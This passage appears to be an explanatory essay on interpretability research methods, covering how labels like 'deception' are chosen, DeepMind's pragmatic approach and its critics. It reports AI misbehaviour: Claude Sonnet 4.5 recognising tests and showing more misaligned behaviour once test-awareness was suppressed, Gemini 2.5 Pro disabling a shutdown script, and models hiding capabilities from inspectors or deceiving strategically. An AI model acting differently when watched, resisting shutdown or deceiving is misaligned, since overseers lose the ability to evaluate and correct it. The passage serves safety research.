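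Researchers also need to do conceptual work when an experiment has gone well. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits. One hides from inspectors that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to get emergency help. A researcher might label all three "deception" because they all withhold information. The label would be an accurate summary, but a developer who removed all three circuits would make the model more dangerous in the last two cases.

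Williams and colleagues admit that few interpretability papers draw on philosophy. Their examples show that philosophy can help researchers design a better test, but not how often they would have designed the same test without it.

### Does a useful interpretation have to be true?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a different remedy and now judges its work by whether it helps with a practical task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team says Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic was already working in a fairly similar way.

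Working with sparse autoencoders helped persuade the team. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but couldn't say how useful a smaller error was. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. They still think autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

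Their main example of useful work is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. To make it less likely to treat the situation as a test, researchers took a direction in the activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internal workings.

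Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking at its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. A chain of thought can be unfaithful, but the team checked this one by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

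Neither example requires a complete account of the model, but both depend on a particular claim being true. If subtracting the direction had made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse in general, the 8 per cent would not be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty.

False interpretations can be useful too. Sailors can find their latitude by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, and some false sentences help natural language autoencoders reconstruct activations. But a false interpretation can fail when conditions change. The sailors' model couldn't be used to steer a spacecraft to Mars. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail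 on a model that deceived people strategically. This is a serious limitation because much safety research aims to prepare for models that don't exist yet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark can itself produce spurious findings if nobody compares the result with a suitable control.

Critics worry that researchers will pursue usefulness at the expense of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, only the work that outperforms those methods survives, whether or not it explains anything. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do.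 It also counts correctly predicting something about a model as a practical task, which leaves more room for understanding than the critics suggest.

How accurate an interpretation must be depends on what it is used for. Suppose a feature labeled "bat (animal)" actually responds to anything that lives in caves. A monitor could use it for years without trouble to separate conversations about wildlife from conversations about cricket. But someone who wants to know whether "bat" means the animal in a particular output can't rely on the monitor's success, because the feature would have been just as active if the model had been about to write about a bear.
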